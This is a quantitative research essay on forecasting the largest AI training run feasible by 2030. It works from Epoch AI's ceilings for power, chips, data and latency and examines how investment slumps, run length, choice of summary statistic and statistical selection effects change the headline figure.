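so the median of the minimum is now about 7e28. The table combines the two changes (calculated here).

| | Median of the minimum | Chance of clearing 2e29 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ceilings, no slump | 1.0e29 | 32% |
| Power and chips correlated at 0.5, no slump | 1.2e29 | 37% |
| Independent ceilings, 20% chance of a slump | 7e28 | 26% |
| Correlated at 0.5, 20% chance of a slump | 8e28 | 31% |

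A forecaster who adds a correlation, believing that it accounts for the risk of a crash, makes the forecast more optimistic.

Whether the slump belongs in the calculation depends on whether the ranges already include it. Even the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges for chip production and data-centre power assume steady growth, so neither range covers a world in which purchases stay flat. Adding the slump lowers the 10th percentile of the power ceiling from 2e28 to about 9e27 (calculated here). For a forecaster who thinks 2e28 already allows for a crash, adding the slump would count it twice.

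A tenfold slump has also become hard to imagine. If annual additions to the world's stock of AI chips grow 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the recent trend, the stock will reach about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. At a 26% share, one run could use about 10 million of them, a tenth of Epoch AI's median for 2030. The chip ceiling would therefore end up ten times lower than that median only if sales stopped completely after 2026. If annual additions stayed at their 2026 level until the end of 2029, one run could use about 30 million, or roughly a third of the median. A 20% chance of a threefold slump gives a median of the minimum of about 8.5e28 (all calculated here).

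For the median, the probability of a slump matters more than its depth. A 20% chance of a slump that stopped training completely would lower the median only to about 6e28, and a 50% chance of a threefold slump would lower it to about the same level. Depth matters more at the bottom of the forecast, where a 20% chance of a tenfold slump cuts the 10th percentile from 1.2e28 to 6e27 (calculated here).

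### A condition

The forecast in *AI in 2030* depends on investment continuing to grow. In that report, Epoch AI described investment as a key uncertainty that interacts with all the other bottlenecks. It listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a shift in how developers build AI. Similarly, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats the 2024 report as evidence that a 2e29 run is technically feasible, but not that developers will be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one. Their willingness will probably depend on whether the models trained along the way keep improving enough to be worth the money.

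Making the forecast conditional on the supply of capital separates the engineering question from the financial one, which is useful because different people know about each. The drawback is that the forecast gives no overall probability until someone supplies the probability of the condition. If a 2e29 run has a 32% chance of being feasible without a slump and a 2% chance with a tenfold slump, the overall chance is 32% only for a reader who is sure there will be no slump. If the tenfold slump is as likely as not, the overall chance is 17% (calculated here).

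The condition also has to be specific. "If investment is sustained" could mean that spending stays at its current level or that it keeps growing as fast as before. In the common-driver table, the median run is nearly four times larger when capital is at its 90th percentile than when it is at its median, and a reader could describe either case as sustained investment.

### The evidence on investment

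A $200 billion cluster seems less strange than it did in 2024 because spending has grown so quickly. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from at least $640 billion in their January plans. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down.

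That money also pays for buildings, warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Alphabet is on course to spend about $200 billion in 2026, and in the third quarter about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking, which suggests roughly $130 billion a year. If it bought at that rate from 2026 to 2029, the hardware would be worth about $280 billion at 2030 prices. If a company could put only a third of its chips into one run, a six-month run of 2e29 would require a stock worth about $300 billion (all calculated here). So a company like Alphabet could nearly afford the headline run without raising its annual spending, although some of those servers would be doing other work.

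Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle can no longer pay for all their spending on property and equipment out of their earnings. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to early 2026, this spending grew about 70% a year while their operating cash flow grew about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, according to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow, and the four largest spenders' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months was down 70% from a year earlier. Any further growth in spending has to be funded from reserves, borrowing or new shares.

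Lenders and shareholders became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Global issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September (Parekh 2026, *AI*, a newsletter post). Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, erasing $500 billion of market value (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). By late November, bonds due in 2031 from the AI chip rental company CoreWeave yielded almost 18% (Reuters, *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*). In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, Krugman (2026) predicts that the money for the announced projects won't be there, because the build-out now depends on huge borrowing and the companies are unlikely to earn enough to justify it.

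*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) presents a model in which exponential growth in training spending can be profitable as long as hardware or model efficiency keeps improving exponentially and data doesn't run out. If hardware stops improving, developers could not profitably sustain the fivefold annual growth in spending that the paper takes as the current rate. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow only about 2.5 times a year, so the gap between current and sustainable growth may be much smaller than the paper suggests.

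Borrowing conditions have worsened most for the weakest borrowers. Head Topics' *AI Debt Selloff Highlights Risks in Data Center Projects* reports that the extra interest investors demand on bonds for data-centre projects rose by a median of 1.18 percentage points over three months. For Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft it rose by 0.15 points. The large cloud companies have still raised $279 billion in bonds this year, more than 2.5 times their total for 2025. Even CoreWeave expects to borrow at 7 to 7.5% against its Nvidia chips, in a loan that would cover more than 90% of the related spending.

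### Why the money may keep coming

Strong demand is the best argument that capital will remain available. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum reports, and the company spent less than analysts had expected partly, it said, because other firms delivered capacity late. Late deliveries are a physical bottleneck, which the ceilings for power and chips already cover. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and its chief executive told investors that the company can fund the plan. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which would be hard to abandon quickly.

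The longer-term case for investment rests on how much AI could earn. AI developers' revenue was growing about threefold a year when Epoch AI wrote *AI in 2030*, and at that rate would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so systems that could replace even a small part of that labour would justify trillions of dollars in investment. But this argument depends on larger models being able to do the work, which is what investors are unsure about. Epoch AI itself describes how investment could fall if progress stalled, with companies cutting back on training and concentrating on serving the models they already had.

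The evidence favours a slower build-out over a collapse, at least for the companies most likely to attempt the largest run. A credit squeeze would hit indebted chip renters and data-centre builders first. It would reduce the world's total supply of AI computing, but the richest company's share of what remained would probably rise. That would offset part of the loss for the largest run. OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed, because they depend on outside investors and other companies' data centres.

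### Lead times

The timing of a slump matters as much as whether one happens, because the equipment for a 2030 run takes years to build. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing scale adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the result. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion at once, since a mistake would be ruinous. They would rather fund a tenfold step, see what it earns, and then decide on the next one. Because each step takes longer than the last, investors wait longer for evidence, and growth slows even if nobody loses confidence.

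OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in mid-2025, and that total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates. The last column, calculated here, shows the latest date for a commitment if the result is to be ready by the end of 2029.

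| What the developer needs | Scale of investment | Lead time | Latest commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | Mid-2029 |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | End of 2027 to end of 2028 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | End of 2026 to end of 2027 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | End of 2027 |
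| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | End of 2024 to end of 2025 |

A boom in 2027 would come too late to fund another leading-edge factory, so it could raise the 2030 chip ceiling only through upgrades to existing plants. A slump in 2027 would do much more damage, because it would hit factory upgrades and the largest power and data-centre projects just as they needed funding. A slump in 2029 would come after most of the construction and would mainly affect the decision to use the hardware for one enormous run.

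These lead times aren't fixed. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes one to two years, and Epoch AI thinks the effect of scale on lead times could be half as large as its main estimate. The analysis also applies more directly to a developer's total stock of computing than to its largest run, because a developer can keep enlarging its runs for another year or two by giving training a bigger share of the chips it already has.

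## How far do modelling choices move the 2030 figure?

Two forecasters who accept all four of Epoch AI's ranges can still publish different figures for 2030, because they must also decide which summary to report, which ceilings to count, how long a run lasts and what shape to give each curve. To measure how much each decision matters, we hold the ranges fixed and change one decision at a time. We start from the fitted example with four independent lognormal ceilings, where the median largest run is 1.0e29 FLOP and a run of 2e29 FLOP has a 32% chance of being feasible. All the combined figures that follow are new calculations from Epoch AI's published ranges, not Epoch AI's own results.

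### Which number to report

Summarising the same simulated futures in five ways gives five different headline figures. The last column is the yearly growth in training compute needed to reach each figure in six years, starting from the 3.8e25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

| Summary (calculated here) | Figure | Chance that a run this size is feasible | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the minimum | 9e28 | 54% | 3.7 times |
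| Median of the minimum | 1.0e29 | 50% | 3.7 times |
| Minimum of the medians | 2.0e29 | 32% | 4.2 times |
| Arithmetic mean of the minimum | 2.6e29 | 26% | 4.4 times |
| Minimum of the arithmetic means | 1.0e30 | 5% | 5.5 times |

The highest 2030 figure is 11 times the lowest. A forecaster who averages each ceiling and then picks the smallest average gets a training run that is feasible in one future out of twenty.

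The arithmetic mean of the minimum is higher than the smallest median, although the median of the minimum never can be. A mean adds up sizes, so a future with a run of 2e30 counts as much as twenty futures with runs of 1e29. The largest feasible run exceeds 6e29 in only a tenth of the simulated futures, but those futures account for about half of the mean. The power ceiling alone is even more skewed, with a mean of 1.0e30, five times its median. Taking the minimum removes many of these large outcomes, because chips or data usually limit the run first, but enough remain to raise the mean. With narrower ranges, the skew would be weaker and the mean of the minimum would fall below the smallest median.

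The best summary statistic depends on the question. The median suits a reader who wants a run size that is as likely as not to be feasible. The arithmetic mean suits someone whose costs or profits rise in proportion to FLOP, such as a chip supplier. The geometric mean is better for forecasting what models will be able to do, because test scores tend to rise by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimates this gain at about 14 percentage points on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. At that rate, the gap between 9e28 and 2.0e29 FLOP corresponds to about 5 percentage points.

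### Why a factor of two matters here

A factor of two matters for the question Epoch AI asked in 2024, whether training compute could keep to its historical trend, though it is a small error for most other uses of a forecast this uncertain. The trend leads to 1.8e29, close to the middle of the power range. If the limit is the smallest median, 2.0e29, the trend just fits beneath it. If the limit is the median of the minimum, 1.0e29, the trend passes it about six months early, and compute could grow at most 3.7-fold a year.

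The growth trend is uncertain too. Epoch AI's later estimate is fivefold growth a year, with a 90% interval of four to six times. Over six years from the same starting point, that interval gives a training run of 1.6e29 to 1.8e30 FLOP. Fivefold growth gives about 6e29 FLOP, and under the 2024 ranges a run that large has only about a 10% chance of being feasible.

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projects a lower figure of about 1e29 FLOP for the largest models by 2030 if the trend continues. This is the median of the minimum, so a run of this size has a 51% chance under the same ranges that give the 2e29 run a 32% chance. Whether scaling can continue therefore depends about as much on the choice of trend line as on the choice of summary.

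### Which ceilings to count

Leaving out a ceiling can only raise the forecast, but the effect varies a lot.

| Ceilings counted (calculated here) | Median of the minimum |
|---|---|
| All four | 1.0e29 |
| Without latency | 1.0e29 |
| Without data | 1.4e29 |
| Without chips | 1.3e29 |
| Without power | 3.8e29 |

Dropping data raises the median slightly more than dropping chips does, although Epoch AI named chips as the second constraint. There is a reasonable case for dropping data, because Epoch AI left synthetic data out of the range but wrote that it might let scaling continue indefinitely if a large amount of compute went into it. A forecaster who believes this should remove the data ceiling and lower the power and chip ceilings, because generating the text would use roughly half of the compute. The two changes nearly cancel. Halving the power and chip ceilings would reduce the 1.4e29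 to about 7e28 if the forecast counts only the final training, but leave it unchanged if the forecast counts generation as part of the run.

The harder decision is whether to add a ceiling for data movement, which makes three-month runs inefficient past either 2e28 or 3e30 FLOP, depending on how fast useful batch sizes grow. The higher figure rests on the formula of Zhang and colleagues, which Epoch AI reports as

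useful batch = 17.75 × D^0.47,

where D is the number of training tokens. A 2e28 run needs about 3e14 tokens, so the useful batch would be about 110 million tokens (calculated here), almost twice the size rumoured for GPT-4.

Treating the lower figure, 2e28, as a hard ceiling would make the largest feasible run exactly 2e28 in about 85% of futures and smaller in the rest, so uncertainty about power and the model's other inputs would hardly matter. That would be a mistake, because developers can exceed the limit at a price. A hard ceiling at the higher figure, 3e30, would barely change the forecast.

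A compromise is to treat the two figures as the ends of an 80% interval. The new ceiling then has a median of 2.4e29, close to the power ceiling's, and the median of the minimum falls from 1.0e29 to about 6e28. Halving the fraction of top speed that the chips reach also gives about 6e28, though it does so by lowering the power and chip ceilings instead of adding a new one. The agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that accounting for data movement lowers the median by somewhat less than a factor of two.

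### A maximum inside the minimum

The power ceiling combines three estimates, according to Appendix A of Epoch AI's 2024 report. The model takes the smaller of two runs, the one that a network of data centres could power and the one that the links between them could support. It then takes the larger of that result and the run that the best single campus could power.

Taking the maximum of uncertain options raises a forecast for the same reason that taking the minimum lowers it. Suppose two options are independent and have the same distribution. The larger one is below a given level only if both are, so for that to happen half the time, each must be below the level about 71% of the time (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). The median of the larger option is therefore the 71st percentile of each, and the median of the smaller one is the 29th. With a spread as wide as that of the power ceiling, the larger option's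 median is 2.7 times the shared median, and the smaller option's is the shared median divided by 2.7 (calculated here).

To see how much the two steps matter in Epoch AI's case, we can fit a lognormal to each published range and treat the three estimates as independent.

| Step (calculated here) | Published 80% range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Network, limited by power | 2e28 to 2e30 | 2.0e29 |
| Network, limited by bandwidth | 3e29 to 2e31 | 2.4e30 |
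| Smaller of the two | 2e28 to 2e30 | 1.8e29 |
| Best single campus | 1e28 to 3e29 | 5.5e28 |
| Larger of the network and the campus | 2e28 to 2e30 | 2.4e29 |

The campus option raises the median by a third, even though the typical campus could support less than a third of what the typical network could. It helps when the network estimate is low and the campus estimate is high. If the two estimates always fell at the same percentile, the median would stay at 1.8e29. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between campus size and the growth of total capacity, so its result should lie between 1.8e29 and 2.4e29. The published range is 2e28 to 2e30 at every stage, but its endpoints are given to only one significant digit, which is too coarse to show a change of this size.

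The order of the two steps also matters in principle. Taking the maximum first and then applying the bandwidth limit would impose that limit on the single campus, which doesn't need links to other sites. The result would sometimes be lower than Epoch AI's but never higher. The median would fall only from 2.4e29 to 2.3e29, because bandwidth rarely sets the limit.

A more serious objection is that taking the maximum assumes the developer knows which option will turn out better. Campuses and networks take years to build, so the developer has to commit to one before learning how much power either will provide. If it had to commit completely, it would choose the network and get a median of 1.8e29. The extra 0.6e29 from taking the maximum depends on being able to wait, so a real developer would get only some of it. In the full forecast, applying both steps to the fitted power range raises the median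 of the minimum from 1.0e29 to at most 1.3e29.

The model also sets a floor on AI's share of power. Epoch AI subtracts ordinary services from the total to find the power left for AI, and it doesn't let ordinary services grow faster than the total. Forecasts for growth in ordinary services range from about 8% to 11% a year. Without this limit, if ordinary services grew 11% while the total grew 10%, less than 2 GW would remain for AI in 2030. With it, AI keeps its present share of the total, which would be about 5 GW (calculated here). The limit is sensible, since a company short of power could move it from web hosting to AI, but it means that the bottom of the power range partly reflects an assumption about what companies would choose.

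### Run length

The model maximizes over sites but draws the length of the run at random. The developer chooses both, so the model should treat them alike.

Epoch AI assumed that training runs would last two to nine months, but its worked examples use different lengths. A run of 2e29 FLOP lasts three months in the estimate of chip cost and six months in the estimate of chip numbers. For power demand, Epoch assumed a run three times as long as Llama 3.1's 72 days, or about seven months. The example of a single 5 GW campus needs more than 300 days, which exceeds the nine-month maximum. Epoch noted that the same campus could manage only about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days.

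These examples are all correct, but they describe very different projects. The table keeps Epoch AI's ranges and fixes the run length instead of drawing it at random. The second column scales the 5 GW example. The other two columns remove the part of the power and chip ranges that comes from run length, assuming run length is independent of the other inputs.

| Run length (calculated here) | Power needed for 2e29 | Median of the minimum | Chance of clearing 2e29 |
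|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 23 GW | 6e28 | 17% |
| 3 months | 16 GW | 8e28 | 25% |
| 6 months | 8 GW | 1.5e29 | 41% |
| 9 months | 5 GW | 2.0e29 | 51% |

A developer willing to train for nine months has three times the chance that a developer stopping after two months has. Training for nine months instead of three triples the power and chip ceilings, but the median of the lowest ceiling rises by a factor of only 2.5 because the data ceiling doesn't depend on training time.

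The latency ceiling rises much faster than the others. If *t* is the length of the run, *B* the number of tokens in a batch, *n* the number of layers and *d* the delay for each multiplication, then the largest model that a developer can train, in parameters, is

N = t × B / (80 × n × d).

Epoch AI derives this ceiling by dividing the available time by the number of batches. The time per batch must cover four delays in every layer. With a three-month run, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and delays of 9 microseconds, the largest model has about 400 trillion parameters. Compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so tripling the length of the run raises the ceiling about ninefold, provided batch size and depth grow at similar rates.

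Random sampling suits quantities that the developer can't control or know in advance, such as how many transformers will arrive by 2029, but not the developer's own decisions, such as how long to train. Suppose a simulated developer has 5 GW and is randomly assigned a run length of two months. The simulation records a largest run of about 4e28, although the same developer could have reached 2e29 by training for nine or ten months. The figure is low because the run stopped early, but the simulation attributes it to a shortage of power.

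One remedy is to publish a separate forecast for each run length, as in the table. Another is to let the developer choose the best length in each simulated future, up to the point where competitors who start later would overtake the run. That limit is uncertain, so it makes sense to sample it. With Epoch AI's estimate of about nine months, the median of the minimum would be about 2.0e29 (calculated here). This matches the published headline, though nothing in the 2024 report suggests that Epoch AI arrived at its figure this way.

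This calculation leaves out that a longer run has to start earlier, when there is less hardware. If training has to finish by the end of 2030, a nine-month run starts seven months before a two-month one. *AI in 2030* puts the growth of installed AI computing capacity at 2.3 times a year. At that rate, the longer run would start with about 40% less capacity, so it would be 2.8 times as large as the shorter one, not 4.5 times (calculated here). The developer could avoid part of this reduction by adding chips during training.

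Epoch AI notes that training runs rarely last more than six months, and *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. If they stay at that length, the median limit on the runs developers choose to do would be about 6e28, although they could do larger ones.

The share of chips that goes into one run raises the same problem. In the 2024 model, one run gets about 26% of the available capacity. According to Epoch AI's 2025 report, a single frontier run was then using about 2.5% of the installed total, and the report treats this as evidence that runs have room to grow faster than the total. If the share stayed at 2.5%, the median of the minimum would be only about 1.2e28 (calculated here). Developers could raise the share, so a forecast of the largest feasible run shouldn't use 2.5%, but a forecast of the largest run that will happen should account for it.

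### The shape of the curves

The metalog, which Epoch AI used for each input instead of a lognormal, is a formula for the value at any chosen percentile. With three guesses to match, the formula has three coefficients:

value at percentile y = a + b × ln(y / (1 − y)) + c × (y − 0.5) × ln(y / (1 − y)).

The first coefficient is the median, the second controls the width, and the third makes one side longer than the other. This form suits simulation because the computer only has to draw a random percentile and put it into the formula.

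Epoch AI's low, central and high guesses for annual growth in US data-centre power are 10%, 15% and 30%, which give metalog coefficients of 15, 4.6 and 5.7. The 1st percentile is then 7% a year and the 99th is 49% (calculated here). A bell curve through the same 10% and 30% would have its centre at 20%, well above Epoch AI's central guess. The metalog matches all three guesses, but it is unreliable around 49% because nobody supplied a guess that far out. The tail matters because growth compounds. Starting from 40 GW, six years of 49% growth would lead to more than 400 GW of data centres by 2030, about a third of all US generating capacity today. Epoch AI also limits the total using projections for the whole US power system, which should rule out the most extreme cases.

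Replacing the lognormals with metalogs has little effect on the median. Fitting a metalog to the logarithm of each ceiling, with Epoch AI's own median of 9e29 for chips, raises the median of the minimum by about 4%, to 1.1e29. The chance that the minimum exceeds 2e29 rises from 32% to 34%. Moving the middle of the power range from 2.0e29 to 2.4e29, with both ends unchanged, has a larger effect, raising the median to 1.2e29 (all calculated here). A forecaster should therefore spend more effort on the central guess for power than on the type of curve.

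The arithmetic mean is far more sensitive to the choice of curve. The fitted lognormal for power has a mean of 1.0e30, but a metalog on the logarithm, matched to the same 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, has an infinite mean. Its upper tail shrinks so slowly that the average keeps rising as draws are added. This happens whenever the 90th percentile is at least 81 times the 10th, and for power it is 100 times. An infinite expected supply of electricity is not believable, but the three percentiles alone cannot rule out either curve. This is a strong reason not to report a mean for any single ceiling. The mean of the minimum of all four ceilings is safer, because one ordinary ceiling keeps the minimum low even when the draw for another is extreme.

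Simulation noise is negligible by comparison. With 10,000 draws, the median of the minimum has a standard error of about 2%, and a probability near 32% has an error of half a percentage point. With 1,000 draws, the median's error would be about 6% (calculated here). Epoch AI rounds its headline figure to one digit, so 2e29 could represent anything from 1.5e29 to 2.5e29, and this rounding adds more than ten times as much uncertainty as the simulation noise.

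### What "likely" means

Epoch AI expresses several degrees of confidence in the same size of run in its 2024 report. In the introduction, it writes that runs of 2e29 "will likely be feasible" by the end of the decade. In the next sentence, it calls a run of that size, described by comparison with GPT-4, "very likely possible". At the end of the introduction, it calls runs of "around 2e29" "likely possible", and later in the report it writes that runs of "up to 2e29" would be feasible.

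Epoch AI doesn't define "likely" or "very likely". On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Under Epoch AI's ranges, a run of 2e29 FLOP has a 32% chance of being feasible if the ceilings are independent, and at most 50% under any dependence. The run that is 66% likely to be feasible is about 5.5e28 FLOP with independent ceilings and 9.5e28 with ceilings that always move together. For a 90% chance, the figures are 1.2e28 and 2e28 (calculated here). So the largest run that is "very likely" to be feasible on this scale is at most a tenth of Epoch AI's 2e29.

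"Up to" is ambiguous. It can mean that the ceiling itself is about 2e29, a central estimate that fits an even chance, or that every run below 2e29 will be feasible, which is a much stronger claim. The Decoder's article *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030* was more cautious. It reported that runs of up to 2e29 "could be technically feasible", and "could" fits a one-in-three chance well.

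If "likely" rests on Epoch AI's view that its supply estimates are conservative, the word reflects a judgement that isn't in the numbers, and readers can't tell how large its effect is.

Epoch AI's report doesn't include a combined distribution, which would have settled the question. Its final chart shows the four ceilings side by side, with a dark box for the middle half of each range and a lighter one for 80%, and the text then gives a figure of 2e29 FLOP. The trend line and the middle of the power range both round to that figure, so readers can't tell from the number alone which one Epoch AI had in mind. The report links to the model's code, and if all four ceilings come from the same random draws, taking the smallest in each draw and plotting the result would be a small addition.

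Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise considers investment, data, power, chips and latency one at a time, and concludes that none of them is clearly a barrier to continued growth before 2030. The five together could still be a serious barrier. If each had an independent 80% chance of not limiting growth, the chance that none of them limited it would be 33% (calculated here).

### The choices side by side

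Each row changes one thing from the first row and leaves the four published ranges alone.

| Choice (calculated here) | Figure reported | Chance of clearing 2e29 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: median of the minimum, four independent lognormal ceilings | 1.0e29 | 32% |
| Report the geometric mean of the minimum | 9e28 | 32% |
| Report the minimum of the medians | 2.0e29 | 32% |
| Report the arithmetic mean of the minimum | 2.6e29 | 32% |
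| Report the minimum of the arithmetic means | 1.0e30 | 32% |
| Leave out data | 1.4e29 | 40% |
| Add data movement as a range from 2e28 to 3e30 | 6e28 | 18% |
| Add data movement as a hard limit | 2e28 | 0% |
| Fix the run at two months | 6e28 | 17% |
| Fix the run at nine months | 2.0e29 | 51% |
| Apply the bandwidth and campus steps to the power range | 1.3e29 | 36% |
| Use metalogs instead of lognormals | 1.1e29 | 34% |
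| Repeat the simulation with another 10,000 draws | within about 2% | within about half a point |

The choice of summary changes the figure but not the forecast, so the last column stays at 32% in those rows. Publishing the chance that the largest feasible run exceeds a stated size would avoid this problem.

Run length and data movement change the forecast itself, and they can reinforce each other. If runs last two months and slow data movement halves the chips' useful speed, the median is about 3e28. If runs last nine months and data isn't a constraint, it is about 3e29 (both calculated here). Both are defensible readings of the same four ranges, but they differ by a factor of ten, which is as much as the most extreme choice of summary moves the figure.

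## When does taking the minimum make the forecast too low?

The median of the minimum, 1.0e29 FLOP, should replace the headline of 2e29 only if Epoch AI's ranges describe the ceilings developers will face. Those ranges may be too low, because the smallest of several estimates often has the largest downward error, Epoch AI describes its supply estimates as conservative, and developers can work around some shortages. Unless a source is named, the figures below are new calculations, most of them from Epoch AI's published ranges.

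### Mistaken estimates and uncertain futures

Suppose the true limit is 2e29 because power and chips would each allow a run of exactly that size. An analyst estimates both ceilings, with independent errors of 0.3 powers of ten, or about a factor of two either way. Neither estimate is biased on its own, but the smaller of the two is typically about 1.4e29, because an estimate with a downward error is more likely to be the smaller one. An analyst who reports the smaller estimate will therefore usually forecast too low.

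Clark's formula gives the same typical minimum whether the ranges describe how supply could turn out or only analysts' mistakes, but in the second case that minimum is too low a forecast. For Epoch AI's power and chip ranges, the formula gave a typical minimum of 1.3e29 FLOP, while the smaller of the two medians was 2e29. If the ranges describe how supply could turn out, the typical largest run is 1.3e29, and a forecast of 2e29 is too high. If the ceilings were already fixed at 2e29 and 7e29 and the ranges described only analysts' mistakes, the largest run would be 2e29, and the typical smallest estimate would be about a third too low.

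Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the opposite problem, in which someone picks the option with the highest estimated value. The estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three options of equal true value and estimates that have a standard deviation of 1, the average overestimate is 0.85. The effect shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error, which raised the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 for options one standard deviation apart. The medians for power and chips are only about three-quarters of a standard deviation apart, so the effect would matter for them.

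Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a belief about the quantity before seeing the estimate, and moves each estimate towards it:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average,

where w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. A noisy estimate gets a small w and moves a long way.

To see how this affects the minimum, suppose the true ceilings for two inputs vary around 2e29 across many forecasts with a spread of 0.3, and the errors in their estimates also have a spread of 0.3. Then w is one half, and each adjusted estimate is halfway between the raw estimate and 2e29 on a logarithmic scale.

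| Procedure | Typical result |
|---|---|
| True smaller ceiling | 1.35e29 |
| Take the smaller raw estimate | 1.15e29 |
| Simulate the minimum around the raw estimates | 1.0e29 |
| Take the smaller adjusted estimate | 1.5e29 |
| Simulate the minimum around the adjusted estimates | 1.35e29 |

Simulating around the raw estimates makes the forecast worse because it counts the errors twice, while adjusting the estimates without simulating makes it too high. Only doing both gives the right answer on average. So simulating the minimum is right when each ceiling's distribution is a well-calibrated belief, meaning that about 10% of such ceilings turn out below their 10th percentiles, and likewise for other percentiles.

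If the beliefs are sound, the forecaster needs no correction for having picked the smallest ceiling. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid, who explains that a Bayesian belief already takes all the data into account, so choosing a quantity after seeing the data doesn't change the belief about it. The paper also describes an exception. If someone repeats an experiment with the same underlying success rate and reports it only after at least two successes, a reader who ignores that filter will overestimate the rate. A similar error would occur here if analysts studied power closely only because a rough early estimate had come out low.

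Epoch AI's ranges are closer to beliefs than to raw measurements, because it chose each input's percentiles using its own guesses and intuitions as well as the evidence it could find. Much of the spread for power and chips also comes from growth that hadn't happened yet in 2024. The data ceiling depends more on existing facts, such as how much text is on the web and how much a model can learn from an image. But a forecaster who doesn't know those facts still has to treat them as uncertain, so the same simulation applies.

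It is harder to tell whether the beliefs are well calibrated. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, study online experiments, where companies launch the features that tested best and then see smaller effects than they measured. They conclude that a well-founded prior can be enough to remove this bias, but that checking its calibration is vital. A company can check its prior against past experiments, but nobody has a record of past ceilings on training compute, and the four ceilings are too different to serve as priors for one another.

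The little evidence available fits the curse. If the lowest estimate was partly a mistake, later evidence should raise it more than the others. The middle of the power range has since risen by a factor of about 3.5, and the middle of the chip range by less than two. But this is a single case, and an investment boom also raised both supplies, so the increases partly reflect real growth rather than corrected errors.

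The economists Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, have a different remedy for limits that are fixed but badly measured. They consider an unknown quantity that must lie below several estimated upper bounds. The smallest estimate is usually too low, so they add a margin to each one, in proportion to its error, before taking the minimum. In the example with two ceilings of 2e29, this means multiplying both estimates by about 1.5, which brings the median of the smaller one back to 2e29. Because an unbiased estimate is impossible in general, they aim for one that is too high at least as often as it is too low.

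If all the spread in Epoch AI's four ranges were measurement error, a margin large enough for a four-way tie would raise each ceiling by one full spread. The smallest ceiling would then be 1.2e30, twelve times the simulated median. This is an extreme case because it treats the growth of the US power supply until 2030 as a fixed number that analysts measured badly.

### Cautious inputs

Epoch AI calls its supply estimates conservative for several reasons. It assumed that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts forecast, but these forecasts can change quickly. In 2022, for example, Georgia Power said it would need 17 times more electricity than it had forecast 18 months earlier. Epoch AI also left out training in 4-bit arithmetic, which researchers have demonstrated but which may not be useful in practice. If 4-bit training doubled the speed of the chips without using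 more power, the power and chip ceilings would both double, and the median of the minimum would rise from 1.0e29 to about 1.8e29.

Multiplying cautious inputs gives a forecast that is more cautious than any of them. Suppose a ceiling is the product of four independent inputs, such as power, efficiency, run length and the share that goes to one run. Each has a spread of 0.3 powers of ten, and the forecaster uses the 30th percentile of each. The product falls at roughly the 15th percentile of the ceiling, because four inputs rarely all come out low together. It is about half the true 30th percentile.

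Cullen (1994) measures the effect both as a percentile and as a ratio in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. She found that caution compounds dramatically in some risk assessments and much less in others. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* criticises US rules for cleaning up toxic waste sites because they compound caution. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted no more than 5 to 10% of the exposed population to face a cancer risk above its goal, but its guidance combined so many cautious assumptions that the required clean-up went much further than that goal needed.

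Epoch AI avoided the simplest form of this mistake by drawing each input from a range instead of multiplying single cautious values. But if it shifted every range downwards, the shifts would still multiply.

Taking the minimum of several cautious ceilings can make the forecast too high. If every ceiling is too low by the same factor, the minimum is too low by exactly that factor. But if the ceilings are cautious only in the sense that each has a 70% chance of turning out higher than stated, the minimum is less cautious than the individual ceilings. For four independent ceilings with the same stated value, the chance that all of them turn out higher is 0.7 to the fourth power, or 24%, so the forecast has a 76% chance of being too high.

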